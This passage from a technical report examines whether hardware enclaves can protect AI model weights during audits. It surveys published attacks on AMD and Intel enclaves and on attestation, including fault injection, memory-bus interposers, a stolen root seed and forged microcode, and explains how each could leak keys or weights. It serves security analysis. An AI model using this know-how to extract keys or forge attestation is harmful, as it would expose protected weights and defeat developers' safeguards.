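If p = 7 and q = 11, then N = 77. If the correct signature is 52 and the faulty one is 30, their difference is 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, which is q, and dividing 77 by 11 gives p. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but the calculation is still easy.

Zhang and colleagues shifted the stack pointer during the calculation in 100 trials, without aiming at a particular instruction. In 49 trials, they got a faulty signature that revealed the whole key. An attempt took less than a tenth of a second on average.

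The second demonstration bypassed the password check in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a machine remotely. OpenSSH calls a function to look up the stored form of the user's password, then compares it with the password the user typed. The attack made the lookup function skip the comparison and return directly to the code that uses the comparison's result. That code treats any nonzero value as a correct password, and the lookup had returned one. The login succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, each within 8 seconds. A failed attempt looked like an ordinary wrong password, so the attacker could try again.

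The third demonstration used sudo, which lets approved Linux users run commands as root, the account with full control of the system. Root can use sudo without a password, and sudo identifies root by its user number, 0. The attackers started with an ordinary account inside the enclave and shifted the stack pointer twice, so that Linux returned 0 instead of their real user number. They gained root access in 16 of 20 attempts. In a fourth demonstration, they redirected the Linux kernel to code of their choice in all 10 runs.

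None of these attacks needed a bug in OpenSSH, sudo or Linux. An audit enclave may have no remote login, but it has other checks that a host might bypass in the same way. The most important is the filter that decides which results may leave. A host working with the auditor could try to make the filter approve a result containing weights. Nobody has demonstrated this, but StackWarp can change both the values a program uses and the order in which its code runs.

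#### AMD's rating and patch

AMD rated StackWarp 3.2 out of 10 (low) on an older version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 (medium) on the newer one. AMD assessed the impact on integrity as low and found none on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the use of StackWarp to steal a private key. The scale also lowers the score if an attack requires administrator rights. That makes sense for ordinary software but not for an enclave, which is meant to protect against the administrator. A developer should therefore look at what an attack achieved rather than rely on the score.

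The researchers reported the flaw on 24 March 2025. AMD released a microcode patch on 14 July, six months before the public announcement in January 2026. For most affected chips, the attestation report shows whether the patch is installed.

Turning off SMT also stops the attack, because the host needs the second thread, but it reduces performance somewhat. Software defences are less complete. One processor feature checks return addresses against a protected copy, which would stop the kernel attack but not the sudo attack, which changes data rather than return addresses.

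### How quickly AMD has fixed these flaws

AMD has patched all four of its recent integrity flaws. It rated RMPocalypse 5.9 (The Hacker News, 2025), and the server maker MiTAC Computing confirms that AMD has released mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also rates Fabricked 5.9. It lists the firmware versions that a remote verifier should require, along with fixes for Zen 3, 4 and 5 from November and December 2025, before AMD announced the flaw in April 2026.

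BREAKFAST is harder for a remote developer to rule out than Fabricked. The more serious of its two flaws, which AMD (2026) rates 8.5, could let an attacker run code on the security processor. AMD released the fixes on the same dates as those for Fabricked, apparently in the same firmware packages, but in September 2026 it removed the attestation values for the BREAKFAST fixes from its notice. A developer can check that a machine has the Fabricked fix and might reasonably guess that it has the BREAKFAST fix too, but AMD no longer provides a value that would confirm it.

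Researchers announced these four attacks within about seven months, from October 2025 to May 2026. Each affected AMD's newest server generation when it was discovered. AMD also finds flaws through its own and outside audits. One that it announced in February 2026, which scored 8.7, could let a privileged attacker turn on a debug interface inside the chip. Because discoveries are coming this fast, more flaws probably remain, and some attackers may find them before AMD does.

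### Intel's record

Intel's SGX had several serious flaws before TDX existed. Foreshadow (2018) made the processor briefly use enclave data that it should have blocked, and recovered the data from traces left in the cache. It also obtained the keys that SGX used for attestation. Intel responded with microcode updates, replaced the affected keys and redesigned later chips. Plundervolt (2019) used a software control to lower the processor's voltage until it made calculation errors, which exposed encryption keys. Intel's update let server owners disable the control and let remote verifiers check that they had done so. Downfall (2023) recovered data that other programs, including enclaves, had left in internal registers. Intel fixed it with a microcode update that slowed some workloads considerably, and its newer server chips were not vulnerable.

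Intel gave Google's security researchers access to the TDX source code. Their first review (Google, 2023) confirmed 10 vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed before TDX products went on sale. The second review, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), found five more. One let the host take over an enclave completely. The other four let a malicious host or enclave read confidential memory belonging to the TDX software. The reviewers also found several bugs that they did not class as vulnerabilities.

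The second review concentrated on features that Intel had added since the first, including live migration, which moves a running enclave from one server to another. Together, these features added 34,862 lines of code to software that every TDX enclave depends on for its security. An audit has little need for live migration, but its code is still part of that software. Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities, and Swidowski and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against Google's customers.

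Researchers have published fewer attacks that corrupt enclaves on TDX than on SEV-SNP, but this doesn't prove that TDX is safer. Zhang and colleagues searched an Intel chip for a flaw like StackWarp and found only crashes, which is some evidence in TDX's favour. Schlüter and colleagues could not test TDX for a flaw like Fabricked, because the software Intel uses to check the interconnect is secret and undocumented. They could study AMD's processors because AMD publishes much of the relevant code. Even Google's reviewers, who had more access than most, did not get the source code for Intel's start-up checks in their second review.

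### Which attacks could be patched

All the attacks below assume that the attacker controls the host's privileged software. The fourth column lists what else each one needs.

| Attack | Year | Product | Further precondition | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | SGX | None | Enclave data and attestation keys | Microcode, new keys |
| Plundervolt | 2019 | SGX | Software control of voltage | Encryption keys | Microcode and firmware |
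| CipherLeaks | 2021 | SEV | Readable ciphertext | RSA and ECDSA keys | Partial; ordinary memory stayed exposed |
| Downfall | 2023 | SGX | Shared processor core | Data from internal registers | Microcode, with a slowdown |
| CacheWarp | 2023 | SEV-SNP | None | Enclave uses outdated data | Microcode for Zen 3 |
| Heckler | 2024 | SEV-SNP, TDX | Unpatched Linux in the enclave | Altered register values | Linux update |
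| WeSee | 2024 | SEV-SNP | Unpatched Linux in the enclave | Data leaks and code injection | Linux update |
| TDXdown | 2024 | TDX | Control of clock speed | Single-stepping | Patched, then bypassed |
| CounterSEVeillance | 2025 | SEV-SNP | Single-stepping | RSA key | Private counters, on Zen 5 only |
| RMPocalypse | 2025 | SEV-SNP | Access during start-up | Full access to enclave memory | Firmware |
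| StackWarp | 2026 | SEV-SNP | SMT turned on | RSA key, login and root access | Microcode |
| TDXRay | 2026 | TDX | Known vocabulary | User prompts | Changes to software in the enclave |
| Fabricked | 2026 | SEV-SNP | Control of start-up firmware | Full access to enclave memory | Firmware |
| BREAKFAST | 2026 | SEV-SNP | None | Full access to enclave memory | Firmware |

Ten of the 14 attacks could be patched on machines already in use. They include all seven that corrupt a confidential virtual machine, among them the three that give the host full access to its memory. The four without a complete patch are CipherLeaks, TDXdown, CounterSEVeillance and TDXRay, which let the host observe the enclave but not corrupt it. A developer has to defend against those four by choosing newer chips where they help and writing the enclave's software so that its memory accesses, branches and repeated values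 don't reveal its secrets.

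## What can someone with physical access to a server's memory learn or change?

Microcode and firmware updates can stop most attacks by the host's software, but they can do little about attacks on the wires between the processor and its memory. Those attacks exploit a weakness in the memory encryption, which is built into the chip. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in their poster *TEE.fail* that Intel has indicated no microcode update can change this encryption.

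*When Memory Lies*, a talk by the researchers who discovered the BadRAM attack, explains that the weaker encryption on server chips makes the processor's access checks more important. But the processor makes those checks before a request reaches the memory bus, the wires between the processor and memory, so they don't stop someone with physical access to the bus.

A passive attacker on the bus only records traffic, and can recognise repeated values if the encryption is deterministic. An active attacker changes the traffic, for example by making the processor read an old value, which goes undetected because nothing checks that the value is the latest one written. Desktop SGX resisted these attacks because, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes, its encryption changed with every write.

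### Watching the traffic

Even good encryption can leave memory addresses exposed, because the processor has to send the memory the address of the data it needs. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded these unencrypted addresses and used them to trace an enclave's memory accesses in fine detail. They couldn't see requests that the processor's cache handled. The equipment was also expensive, at around $170,000 according to an estimate cited by Chuang and colleagues.

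WireTap (2025) read the encrypted data as well, with equipment that cost at most about $1,000. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used an interposer on an Intel server with DDR4, the older of the two memory types in current use. They built a dictionary of ciphertexts for data with few possible values and used it to recover the attestation key from SGX's quoting enclave.

WireTap's interposer didn't fit DDR5, the newer memory that TDX servers use, so the researchers could not test TDX (Keysight, 2025). Keysight, a maker of electronic test equipment, also reported that Intel said TDX's integrity mode mitigated the underlying flaw. Within weeks, the same researchers announced TEE.fail, which worked on DDR5 and broke TDX.

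### How TEE.fail recovers a key

Chuang and colleagues built their DDR5 interposer and recording equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. The equipment could record only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least 16 channels to enable SGX or TDX, so they modified the host's operating system to route the data they wanted through the recorded channel. They also repeatedly emptied the cache to force the processor to fetch the data from memory, and paused the enclave at chosen moments to synchronize it with the recording.

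The researchers targeted the digital signature in Intel's attestation. The signature scheme, ECDSA, uses two secrets: a permanent private key, d, and a new random number, k, that the program generates for each signature. Anyone who learns k for even one signature can calculate d.

To make a signature, the program multiplies P, a publicly known point on a curve, by k. Doing this directly would take too long, so the program first prepares a table of small multiples of P. It then works through k a few bits at a time, copying the matching table entry into a working area at each step. Anyone can know what the table contains, but which entry the program copies is secret.

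This is where deterministic encryption fails. The program copies entries to the same place again and again, so the same entry produces the same ciphertext each time. The attackers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries, watched the copies go past, and looked each one up. Suppose the program takes four bits of k at a time, which gives 16 possible entries (the ciphertexts are invented):

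| Step | Ciphertext on the bus | Matching entry | Bits of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7b20… | 11 × P | 1011 |
| 2 | e94d… | 2 × P | 0010 |
| 3 | 7b20… | 11 × P | 1011 |

At this rate, 64 steps reveal all 256 bits of k, and they all take place during a single signature.

The rest is arithmetic. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the signed message and n is a fixed public number, then

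s = (h + r × d) ÷ k (mod n)

where "mod n" means that only the remainder after dividing by n counts, and division means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied back. Rearranging gives

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r (mod n)

For example, if n = 11, r = 4, s = 5 and h = 6, and the attacker has found that k = 3, then s × k − h = 15 − 6 = 9. The private key is the number below 11 that leaves a remainder of 9 when multiplied by 4 and divided by 11. That number is 5, because 4 × 5 = 20 and 20 − 11 = 9. Real values are 256 bits long, but a computer still solves the equation instantly.

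Chuang and colleagues used this method to recover Intel's provisioning certification key, which is one level above the key that WireTap obtained. A special Intel enclave uses the provisioning key to certify the quoting enclave's attestation key, and both SGX and TDX depend on it. The machine they attacked was fully patched, and Intel's system rated it "UpToDate." Anyone who has the provisioning key can certify their own attestation keys and so pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave.

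### Other secrets a passive attacker can get

Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts inside SGX. Every participating machine holds the same master key in its enclave. The researchers watched one machine's memory and recovered the private key it used to receive secrets, which gave them the master key. They could instead have used their stolen provisioning key to join the network under false pretences, but they did not need it, so better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have stopped them.

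An audit enclave receives the weights key in a similar way, so a host that recovered the enclave's private key could decrypt the weights on another machine. Success would depend on how the enclave's software performs the decryption. The attack on Secret suggests that developers can't assume ordinary cryptographic code is safe.

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD Zen 5 servers. They had turned on Ciphertext Hiding, but that option hides ciphertext only from the host's software, not from an interposer on the bus. As with CipherLeaks, OpenSSL's constant-time code didn't prevent the attack, because the values it stored still depended on the key.

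A passive attacker would get the weights by first obtaining the keys, because reading the weights directly would be much harder. If each weight takes two bytes, a 16-byte block of memory holds eight weights, which have far too many possible combinations for a dictionary. The weights also stay the same while a model answers prompts, so watching them for longer reveals little.

### Sending requests to the wrong place

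The active attacks began with BadRAM in 2024. Every memory module has a configuration chip that reports the module's size when the server starts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains that BadRAM changes this chip to report double the module's real capacity. The processor then assigns addresses to memory that doesn't exist. Those addresses lead to real memory, so each real location has two addresses, called aliases.

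AMD's page-ownership table protects an enclave's page at its proper address. With BadRAM, the host can reach the same page through a second address, the alias, which the table does not mark as protected. The data is still encrypted, but the host can save an old ciphertext and put it back later. CyberInsider reports that the researchers also bypassed SEV-SNP's attestation, so a remote customer could not tell that someone had altered the virtual machine.

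BadRAM needed only about $10 of equipment and brief access to a memory module. Sometimes an attacker may not need physical access at all. In 2026, the University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* described a software-only attack on Windows PCs that also tampered with memory configuration chips. It relied on chips that their makers had left open to changes. Servers may use better-protected modules, but a host can't assume this without checking.

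Sources disagree about whether BadRAM affected Intel. heise online's *BadRAM* lists SGX and TDX among the attack's targets, but the researchers write in *Rogue Memory* that TDX and the server version of SGX already had countermeasures. On those products, trusted firmware looks for aliases when the server starts, and extra data stored with the memory records which addresses are protected. The researchers' account is the better guide because they did the tests. AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware that checks the memory's configuration at start-up.

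**A memory check at start-up can't detect changes made afterwards.** Battering RAM (2025) uses a $50 interposer with switches on the address wires. While the server starts, the interposer passes every address through unchanged, so the firmware finds no aliases (pairs of addresses that lead to the same location). The attacker then flips the switches to create aliases.

On server SGX, Battering RAM could read and change an enclave's data in plaintext. All enclaves on these servers share one memory encryption key, so an attacker could replay a victim's ciphertext into their own enclave and have the processor decrypt it. SEV-SNP prevents this by giving each virtual machine its own key, but Battering RAM still bypassed AMD's fix for BadRAM. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD acknowledged that the attack could compromise both confidentiality and integrity, and said it planned no mitigations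 because the attack was outside its threat model.

### Making a write disappear

Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, because DDR5 sends commands in a different format that makes it impractical to swap addresses on the way to memory. DDRop, published in September 2026, instead stops the processor's writes from taking effect. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5.

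*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the memory's error handling. A memory module discards any command that arrives damaged and sends an alert so that the processor can try again. The researchers built an interposer that damages a chosen write command and then blocks the alert, so the module discards the write and the processor carries on as if it had succeeded. The next time the processor reads that address, it gets the old data.

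CacheWarp had a similar effect, but it exploited a fault inside the processor that microcode could correct. DDRop acts on memory outside the processor, where there is no mechanism for proving that the data is current.

The researchers' most damaging results are on TDX. Each TDX enclave has page tables, which translate the addresses its software uses into physical locations in memory. Intel's trusted firmware encrypts these tables with the enclave's key and doesn't let the host edit them. The attack goes roughly as follows:

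1. The attacker starts an enclave of their own and leaves carefully chosen data in a page of memory.
2. The host asks the firmware to use that page for a new page table. The firmware tries to fill it with empty entries.
3. DDRop drops those writes. The old data is still there, and it decrypts into page-table entries that the attacker chose.
4. The attacker's enclave can now reach any physical address in the server, including memory that belongs to other enclaves.

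De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this works every time. They then used it to turn on debug mode in another enclave. As with Fabricked, the attacker can only overwrite the encrypted setting with noise, and each attempt has a 50% chance of working. After copying the enclave's memory in plaintext, the host restores the setting's original ciphertext. The enclave keeps running, and its attestation looks the same. If it were an audit enclave, the host could copy whatever part of the model was in the server's main memory.

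The researchers also forged a measurement by starting a virtual machine that contained a backdoor and replacing its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate virtual machine. The firmware then signed a genuine report containing the false measurement. In an audit, a key server that accepted this report would send the key to the weights to software the attacker had written.

Intel's claim about integrity mode is partly right. TDX's default setting, logical integrity, stopped none of these attacks. A stronger optional setting, cryptographic integrity, attaches a check value that depends on the enclave's key, so it detects tampering with someone else's enclave and blocks the debug-mode attack. **It doesn't block the forged measurement, because that attacker tampers with their own enclave, under the correct key.** For a developer about to release its weights, the forgery is at least as serious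 as the debug attack.

DDRop also works against server SGX and SEV-SNP, though on their website the researchers describe full control of a victim only for TDX. They told Intel and AMD about the attack before publication.

### What each attack needs

All five attacks assume that the attacker also controls the host's privileged software.

| Attack | Type | Products broken | Equipment cost | Physical access | What the attacker gets | Chip makers' response |
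|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Active | SEV-SNP | About $10 | Brief access to a memory module | Replay of old data, false attestation | AMD firmware update |
| WireTap (2025, DDR4) | Passive | Server SGX | Up to about $1,000 | Interposer and recording equipment | SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025, DDR4) | Active | Server SGX, SEV-SNP | $50 | Interposer | SGX data in plaintext, false attestation on SEV-SNP | Out of scope, no AMD fix planned |
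| TEE.fail (2025, DDR5) | Passive | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Interposer and recording equipment | Intel provisioning key, OpenSSL signing keys | Out of scope, no AMD fix planned |
| DDRop (2026, DDR5) | Active | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 | One visit to fit an interposer | On TDX, plaintext memory and forged measurements | Advance notice to both companies; physical attacks already excluded |

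The costs cover equipment, not the months of expert work behind each attack. But much of that work is now public. De Meulemeester and colleagues have released DDRop's designs and code, so other attackers can reuse them.

### How realistic is this in a guarded data centre?

An organisation that wanted a frontier model's weights would hardly have been deterred by a cost of $170,000, let alone $159. The protection comes from the difficulty of reaching the server while also controlling its software.

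This is considerably harder in a commercial data centre. *TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker has to install an interposer on the machine itself, so tightly guarded sites are more resistant. An intruder would need to find the right server, shut it down, fit the device and restart it without arousing suspicion. A technician could disguise this as maintenance but would still need an accomplice among the administrators.

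TEE.fail is easier to notice than DDRop because it needs recording equipment connected to the server, and the researchers had to slow the memory down so that their old equipment could keep up. Both problems can be overcome. Schneier on Security describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and the researchers built a portable version of their equipment. DDRop's interposer is small, takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. After that single visit, the attacker can do everything else in software, so a guard who watches the server during the audit may have missed the installation.

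Guarding the building doesn't help if someone plants the interposer during shipping or a government compels the cloud company to grant access. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention both possibilities. A developer might reasonably trust a large cloud company's staff and still worry about the country where its servers are located.

In its own facility, an auditor would control the host, have access to the room and be able to take as long as it liked. The closest parallel is the blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues studied, many of which accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, a service that assembles Ethereum transactions inside TDX, could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Some operators had previously dismissed physical attacks as feasible only in a laboratory with expensive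 equipment. Some blockchain services now check that a machine is in a known data centre before trusting it.

TEE.fail reports no known use of its attack in the wild. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack might leave no trace. A passive interposer changes no data, and attackers using DDRop can restore what they altered. Blockchain services are also much less valuable targets than a frontier model. If developers began sending their weights to outside auditors' servers, far more capable attackers would have a reason to attempt these attacks.

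## How can the proof that an enclave is genuine be forged or made worthless?

An attacker who can forge an attestation report doesn't need to break into an enclave. The developer's key server checks only the report, not the machine itself. If the report passes, the server sends the weights key to whoever holds the matching private key, even if that person has an ordinary computer and no enclave.

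Forgery also makes a guarded data centre less reassuring, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its signing key in private, and use that key to sign false reports for a different machine. The attacker still needs to answer the key server's request and get hold of the encrypted weights. The host of an audit can do both, while an outsider would first have to impersonate the host.

### Stolen signing keys

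In 2020, the SGAxe attack used only software to take attestation keys from SGX's quoting enclave, exploiting data that leaked inside the processor. Intel could address that leak with microcode, but microcode can't fix TEE.fail, which reads keys off the memory bus.

TEE.fail also yields a more powerful key, the provisioning certification key. It sits above the attestation key in the chain of signatures that *EnclaveX* (2026) describes:

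Intel's root key → provisioning certification key → attestation key → quote

With the stolen provisioning key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked.

One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's standard verification as "UpToDate," the highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Intel's verification covers the signatures and the firmware version, but customers have to compare the measurement with the expected value themselves. A real attacker would copy in the expected value, so that comparison wouldn't expose the forgery.

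WireTap used a forged report to join a working system, the test network of the Secret blockchain, and received the secret seed that the network's machines share. This is the closest published parallel to a forgery in an audit, because software checked the forged report, accepted it and gave a secret to an impostor.

Each Intel server has its own key, so stealing one compromises only one processor's identity. But as Keysight points out, a verifier can't tell whether a compromised key signed the quote. If a key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can steal the key from whichever one is easiest to reach, anywhere in the world.

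An attacker could also get keys from the chip makers. The Ritual employee suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of every processor they ship, because the companies need them to issue certificates. If so, a government could demand those secrets. The employee acknowledges that this is speculative.

### How AMD ties its keys to firmware versions

AMD's early enclaves gave each chip one permanent attestation key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, steal the key, and then sign reports that listed the newest firmware. To prevent this, SEV-SNP ties the key to the firmware version. The chip hashes a secret root seed repeatedly:

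seed for version v = root seed, hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version 10 gets a seed produced by 245 hashes, and version 9 gets one produced by 246. Anyone with version 10's seed can hash it once more to get version 9's, but they can't reverse a hash to get version 11's. An attacker who breaks old firmware can therefore get the keys only for that version and earlier ones. The chip repeats this process for three layers (the bootloader, the security processor's firmware and the microcode), each with its own version number.

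AMD's certificate for each key lists the firmware versions that go with it. A key server has to check the version numbers in the certificate as well as those in the report, because compromised firmware can write any number in a report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports that this check was missing from Private Inference, WhatsApp's system for running AI features on users' messages inside AMD and NVIDIA enclaves. The WhatsApp app trusted the version in the report, so an attacker with old, compromised firmware could have passed it off as new. Meta fixed this before launch.

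A key server that checks versions properly can require particular security fixes. For example, AMD says that a standard Milan processor, its Zen 3 server chip, has the StackWarp patch if its microcode version is at least DE in hexadecimal (222 in decimal). The key server can reject any lower version.

### The theft of Milan's root seed

These checks work only if the root seed stays secret. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Muyan Shen and Yu Qin extracted it from a Milan processor using software alone. Earlier researchers had obtained such seeds by physically interfering with the processor's voltage.

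The attack begins with MilanLaunchy, which runs the attacker's code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in how Milan decrypts its firmware. AMD disclosed the flaw in 2021 but can't remove it, because the vulnerable start-up code is a permanent part of the chip and still accepts old firmware. AMD instead raised the firmware's version number, so an attacker could still go back to the old firmware but would get only the old version's keys.

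BadFuse, the rest of the attack, gets around that defence. Milan stores the root seed in fuses, tiny components that can change permanently from 0 to 1. The chip stops its firmware from reading these fuses but not from changing them. Shen and Qin found two ways to use this:

- They could make the chip accept firmware that they had signed themselves and labelled as version 255. The formula above hashes version 255's seed zero times, so it is the root seed.
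- They could set one fuse at a time and see whether the chip's key changed. If it did, that bit of the seed had been 0. If not, it was already 1. This ruins the chip's own copy of the seed, but the attacker ends up with a full record of the original.

The attacker needs full control of the host, including the firmware stored on the motherboard, which a company that owns the server has. The attacker can then sign reports for any firmware version, even one that AMD hasn't released. **A report from a Milan processor therefore no longer proves that the machine is up to date, or that an enclave exists at all.** A host could fake having the StackWarp patch, or any other fix that a key server checks by version number.

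Shen and Qin told AMD about BadFuse on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This response is weak because AMD tied its keys to firmware versions so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger new firmware, and BadFuse defeats that protection.

Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so it is unclear whether newer chips protect their fuses better. A developer can avoid the known attack by checking the processor's certificate and refusing Milan processors.

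### Reports borrowed from another machine

An attacker may be able to use a genuine report that belongs to a different machine. NVIDIA's GPU reports have been vulnerable to this.

To check a GPU, the verifier sends it a random number. The GPU signs a report containing this number and measurements of its driver and firmware, and the verifier compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. This establishes that a genuine GPU in confidential mode produced the report recently, but not which confidential virtual machine is using that GPU. An impostor can forward the random number to a protected GPU elsewhere and present the signed report as their own.

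Chuang and colleagues used a GPU report from another computer to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running two applications without enclave protection, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for using a language model.

They also needed a forged TDX quote. Normally, software inside the confidential virtual machine collects the GPU's report. Having checked that software's measurement, the developer can trust it not to use a report from elsewhere. *C8s* (2026) calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" for this reason. If the CPU's quote is false, a genuine GPU report adds no assurance.

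#### Has NVIDIA's weakness been fixed?

Chip makers have begun to link the CPU and GPU reports, but this doesn't yet solve the problem. In June, Intel (2026) described a combined check that still collects separate evidence from the two chips. Intel's service verifies the CPU, NVIDIA's verifies the GPU, and Intel puts both results in one signed document.

A month later, engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA published a draft standard for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) say in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* that customers should release secrets only if a verifier has established that all the components are trustworthy and bound together. However, the field that records whether they are bound is optional and can read "unknown." The draft also defines how to report a binding but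 doesn't specify how the hardware should create one.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report inside the TDX quote, so that one signature covers both. This prevents anyone from swapping the GPU report after the CPU has signed. However, an attacker with a stolen Intel key can still put a borrowed GPU report in a forged quote.

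On newer hardware, the CPU's enclave can also verify a GPU before giving it access to protected memory. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) expected NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs to support this. This check would make it harder for a host to substitute a GPU on a genuine machine. But the developer would still rely on the CPU's quote to know that the check had happened, so a forged quote would defeat it too.

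#### Replaying a CPU's report

The wrong party can also obtain a CPU report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that attestation establishes an enclave's properties, but a separate link has to show that this enclave is the one receiving the data.

In WhatsApp's early design, the enclave's reports contained no timestamp and no random number from the user's device. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could therefore have saved its report and connection keys and used them to impersonate the enclave from any server indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from each connection in the report. In an audit, the key server's random number serves the same purpose, but only if the key server checks that the report contains the number it sent.

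### Microcode that AMD never signed

An attacker can also change how the processor behaves without altering the report. Processors are supposed to accept microcode updates only if the chip maker has signed them, but a team at Google found a way to make AMD's processors accept forged ones. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. CVE-2024-56161 is the flaw that matters for enclaves.

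A signature normally covers a short hash of an update, which is safe only if nobody can find a second input with the same hash. Openwall (2025) traces the flaw to AMD's use of CMAC instead of a proper hash function. CMAC is a code for checking messages between parties who share a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can construct different messages with the same code. Every processor needs the key to check updates, so it was unlikely to stay secret. Once the researchers had it, they could write microcode that the processor accepted as AMD's.

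Google's notice on the oss-sec mailing list describes a demonstration in which forged microcode made the random-number instruction on a Milan server chip and a laptop chip return 4 every time. An audit enclave uses random numbers to generate the key pair for receiving the weights key. An attacker who could predict those numbers could work out the private key and decrypt the weights key on its way to the enclave. The attestation report would still be genuine and contain the correct measurement.

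AMD rated the flaw as high severity and released updated microcode. Some machines also need new security-processor firmware for their reports to show that they have the fix. According to Ubuntu, a complete fix requires a BIOS update from the server's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. The host therefore has to install the fix, and the key server has to check for it. On Milan, a host that has carried out BadFuse could fake the result of that check.

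### What the measurement leaves out

A host may be able to tamper with an enclave without a stolen key or a faulty processor if the measurement doesn't cover everything that affects how the enclave runs. Trail of Bits reported two serious examples in WhatsApp's system. Its audit found 28 issues in total, eight of them high severity.

WhatsApp's enclave loaded some configuration files after the chip had taken the measurement. These files set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. One of these variables tells Linux to load extra code into a program. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to run code that copied users' messages to another server, without changing the attestation report. Meta now restricts what the variables can contain and checks for dangerous ones.

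The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which the host supplies to describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile host could have listed fake devices with access to memory that the enclave was supposed to protect, and used those devices to read messages or encryption keys. Meta added a bootloader that verifies the tables.

This second problem affects more than WhatsApp. ACPI tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs with access to all of the enclave's memory. The Ritual employee's analysis describes an attack called BadAML that exploits this, and reports that the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on an SEV-SNP server. According to the analysis, Google's cloud passes the tables to confidential virtual machines without measuring them, and publishes no signed reference values to check them against. In an audit, a host could use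 such a gap to copy the weights after the key server had released the key to a genuine enclave.

Customers may also be unable to tell what a measurement represents. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines but not the source code, so customers can confirm that the firmware is Google's but can't easily tell what it does. On Azure, TDX's main measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, which keeps separate measurements of the customer's operating system.

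**An ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP report also doesn't show where the machine is or who controls it.** The Ritual employee points out that anyone can run Google's published firmware on their own TDX server and get a quote that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. A developer might believe it was sending its weights to a guarded building when the machine was in an attacker's laboratory, where an interposer could easily be attached. Azure, however, adds a Microsoft signature showing that a machine is in its cloud.

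Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all minor. The issues were mistakes in how Meta had used the enclaves, and software could correct them, so they are a reason to review enclaves carefully rather than avoid them. But an audit enclave may be harder to get right than WhatsApp's, because the test code changes with each audit and every change could load something that the measurement doesn't cover.

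### Revocation, and why a good forgery is hard to detect

If a chip maker learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key's certificate. A verifier should check for revocation before accepting a report. For GPUs, the result from Intel's verification service includes the status of each certificate and the reason for any revocation.

But the chip maker has to know about the theft, which an attacker has no reason to report. Intel's "UpToDate" rating doesn't help, because it describes the machine's firmware and doesn't show whether anyone has copied the machine's key.

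Firmware flaws are easier to deal with because the chip maker can release a fix and mark all older versions as out of date, but the key server still has to act on that information. An illustrative result in the draft by Kostal and colleagues has an overall verdict of "affirming," meaning positive, even though its Intel section lists the machine as "OutOfDate" with two security advisories. A key server that checked only the overall verdict would release its secrets to that machine.

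Neither remedy works well against the most serious thefts. An attacker with a Milan root seed can calculate the key for every future firmware version, so raising the version number doesn't help. If Intel gave a server new keys after TEE.fail, someone with access to the same memory bus could steal those too. The chip maker would have to revoke the certificates of compromised processors one at a time, and the attacker might be the only one who knows which processors those are.

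The developer can't detect the forgery from the report itself, because a signature made with a stolen key is as valid as one made by the chip. Any clue has to come from elsewhere, such as a processor identity the developer doesn't recognise, or the same identity appearing in two places. A key server that accepts only one known processor would catch most forgeries, because the attacker would need that processor's key.

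### How one forged report would release the weights

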